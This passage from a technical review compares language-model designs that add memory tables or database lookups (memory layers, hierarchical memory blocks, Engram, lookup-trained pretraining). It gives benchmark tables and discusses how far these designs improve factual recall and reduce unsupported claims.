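Comparing the query with every key would take too long, so Berges and colleagues build each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys combine into about a million keys, but the search compares the query with only 2,048 half-keys. The table can therefore grow much larger with almost no increase in computation per token.

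All the models in the table below were trained on one trillion tokens, except Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion. The TriviaQA score is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA (F1) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.3 billion | 32.6 | 7.8 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 31.5 | 8.1 |
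| With 1 million memory entries | 3.4 billion | 42.9 | 13.7 |
| With 64 million memory entries | 139 billion | 62.1 | 20.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 64.0 | 25.1 |

The first memory table raised the TriviaQA score by 10 points with almost no extra computation, and larger tables raised it further, as the size explanation predicts. But the largest version needed 139 billion parameters to come close to a 7-billion-parameter model, although the smaller model was trained on twice as much text with ten times the computation. The mixture of experts had about as many parameters as the smaller memory model and gained nothing on TriviaQA. Parameter count predicts factual accuracy poorly when designs differ this much.

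The gain was smaller in a larger network. Adding 64 billion memory parameters to a model with 8 billion ordinary parameters raised its TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 after a trillion tokens of training.

### Memory blocks for each subject

Pouransari and colleagues' system fetches memory once per question instead of once per token. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 clusters, divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this division twice more. They gave each cluster its own block of parameters. For each question, a separate program finds the closest cluster at each level, and the system adds those clusters' blocks to the feed-forward layers. A question about a chemical element might bring in one block for science, a smaller one for chemistry and a still smaller one for metals.

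During training, each document changes only the main network and the blocks for that document's clusters. One system had 410 million main parameters and a bank of 12.7 billion, from which it fetched 50 million at a time. It averaged 45.9% on the seven tests of specific knowledge, compared with 41.1% for an ordinary 410-million-parameter network that had processed the same number of tokens.

The extra 50 million parameters in use can't explain this gain. When the researchers replaced the fetched blocks with a single general-purpose block of the same size, the average fell to 41.8%. The same replacement lowered scores on tests of common knowledge by only 0.6 points. Some of the seven tests also require common sense, so they don't measure recall alone.

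Another experiment confirmed that the system kept some facts in the blocks. When the researchers stopped the system from fetching the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, its accuracy on the atomic numbers of the elements fell from 70% to 20%.

The same task also shows that a gain from added memory does not mean the original network was full. A network with 1.4 billion parameters gave the right atomic number for 17% of the elements that appeared least often in its training text, and adding memory blocks raised this to 83%. Yet the atomic numbers of all 118 elements take fewer than 1,000 bits to store, and Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller network trained on other data, got 96.6% of them right without added memory. Pouransari and colleagues argue that training on text about other subjects overwrites rare facts in an ordinary network, whereas a memory block changes only when training reaches similar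 text. The blocks may therefore have helped by protecting rare facts from being overwritten rather than by adding capacity.

### Engram

Engram, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University, uses the last few words to look up stored memory. Many names and stock phrases always mean the same thing, and *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network wastes computation by working them out afresh each time. The paper cites an earlier analysis in which a model needed about six layers to put together the name "Diana, Princess of Wales".

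Engram uses fixed formulas to convert the last two tokens, and the last three, into row numbers in large tables. Each row holds a list of adjustable numbers. Different phrases can share a row, and a phrase can have several meanings, so the network compares the fetched rows with the context and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1. If the rows for "Princess of Wales" don't fit the sentence, that number should be close to zero.

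Cheng and colleagues trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. All four use 3.8 billion parameters on each token. The first Engram model has the same total size as the mixture-of-experts model, because the researchers removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer to make room for its table.

| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA (%) | PopQA (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, mostly reasoning (%) |
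|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4.1 billion | 33.0 | 15.1 | 42.8 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | 48.8 | 19.2 | 50.9 |
| Engram | 26.7 billion | 50.7 | 19.4 | 55.9 |
| Engram with a larger table | 39.5 billion | 51.8 | 21.2 | 57.5 |

The gain from the first row to the second is good evidence for the size explanation. With the same training text and the same number of parameters used per token, a network with 6.5 times as many total parameters scored 16 points higher on TriviaQA. Moving some of those parameters into a lookup table, as Engram does, added only 2 points on TriviaQA and almost nothing on PopQA's rarer facts. The lookup table helped reasoning more, perhaps because the network identified names sooner and had more layers left for the rest of the problem. The Engram model's fifth layer resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the mixture of experts.

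Engram looks up its table rows by the last few words, which may explain its small gain on facts. In "Dante was born in", the last three words would be the same for anyone, so the table can't supply "Florence". The main network still has to combine the name with the question. In Meta's memory layers, the query depends on the whole sentence so far, which may be why they improved recall more. Meta also used a weaker baseline, a mixture of experts with only four experts at that size.

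Enlarging the table by 12.8 billion parameters raised both trivia scores by less than 2 points. Cheng and colleagues think the larger model needed more training, since its advantage in loss was still growing when training ended. That fits the storage experiments, in which networks had to see each fact many times to fill their capacity.

### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues changed the pretraining objective. They used language models to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and collect them in a database of 54.6 million entries. Each entry links a subject and a relation to a value, such as "Napoleon" and "birth date" to "15 August 1769". They placed a lookup request and the database's reply just before each fact in the training text.

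The training loss leaves out the reply:

$$L = -\sum_{t \,\notin\, \text{replies}} \log \hat{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The model therefore learns to write the request and to continue the text after the reply, but training does not reward it for predicting the reply. In use, the model writes a request, a program finds the closest entry in the database and returns its value, and the model continues from there.

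The comparison model had the same design and trained on the same articles without the lookups. The researchers asked both models to write biographies, then used a program to split each text into separate facts and check them against a trusted source. At 382 million parameters, the source supported 14.0% of the ordinary model's facts and 31.9% of the lookup model's. Llama 2 7B, which is 18 times larger, scored 34.0%, though its training data was not limited to Wikipedia. The lookup model also did better at completing short statements, scoring 58.1% to the ordinary model's 52.0%.

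When Zhao and colleagues disconnected the database, the lookup model completed only 38.5% of the statements, fewer than the ordinary model. The two networks were the same size, but the lookup model held fewer facts in its own parameters. This result provides some of the evidence about pretraining that the reward experiments could not, and it shows that the training objective affects which facts a network stores. It does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the lookup model was also trained on different text and had learned to rely on the database.

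### Errors that remain when the answer is available

Even with the database, about two thirds of the facts in the lookup model's biographies had no support. Both models stated between 32 and 34 facts per biography. We calculate that the database raised the number of supported facts from about 5 to 11 and reduced the number of unsupported ones from about 27 to 23. Some of those 23 may come from faulty entries or poor matches, and others from details that the database doesn't cover. A model could leave out a detail it lacks, so limited storage does not fully explain why it writes unsupported ones.

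Models can also get a fact wrong when the right document is in the prompt. By our calculation from Mallen and colleagues' figures, davinci-003 answered wrongly about 16% of the time even when the paragraph it was given contained the correct answer. In some of those cases, the paragraph may have mentioned the right name in a different context. Current models read much better, and they rarely chose the wrong scientist when Hu and colleagues put full profiles in the prompt. But those profiles were guaranteed to contain the deciding detail, and search results often aren't.

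If the documents lack the answer, the model must still either guess or abstain. Wei and colleagues' reward experiments showed that training can sharply reduce wrong answers without changing a model's size or its access to documents.

Retrieval is an imperfect test of the size explanation because it replaces recall with searching and reading. A small model's correct answer from a document doesn't show that the model would have recalled the fact if it had been larger. A wrong answer could come from the search program, the document or the model. The memory designs avoid this problem because their models still answer closed-book, but the benchmark scores count only correct answers and don't separate errors from abstentions, so they can't show whether a model that stores more facts also guesses less when it hasn't stored the answer.

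A database allows a more direct test, since researchers can delete a fact and then ask the model about it. Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries for some invented authors, and the model kept its other knowledge. But they checked whether its answers resembled those of a model that had never trained on those authors, not whether it abstained. When they disconnected the database completely, the model still wrote biographies, but only 12.8% of the facts in them had support. It had trained on Wikipedia articles, which give a model far more practice at stating facts than at saying "I don't know".
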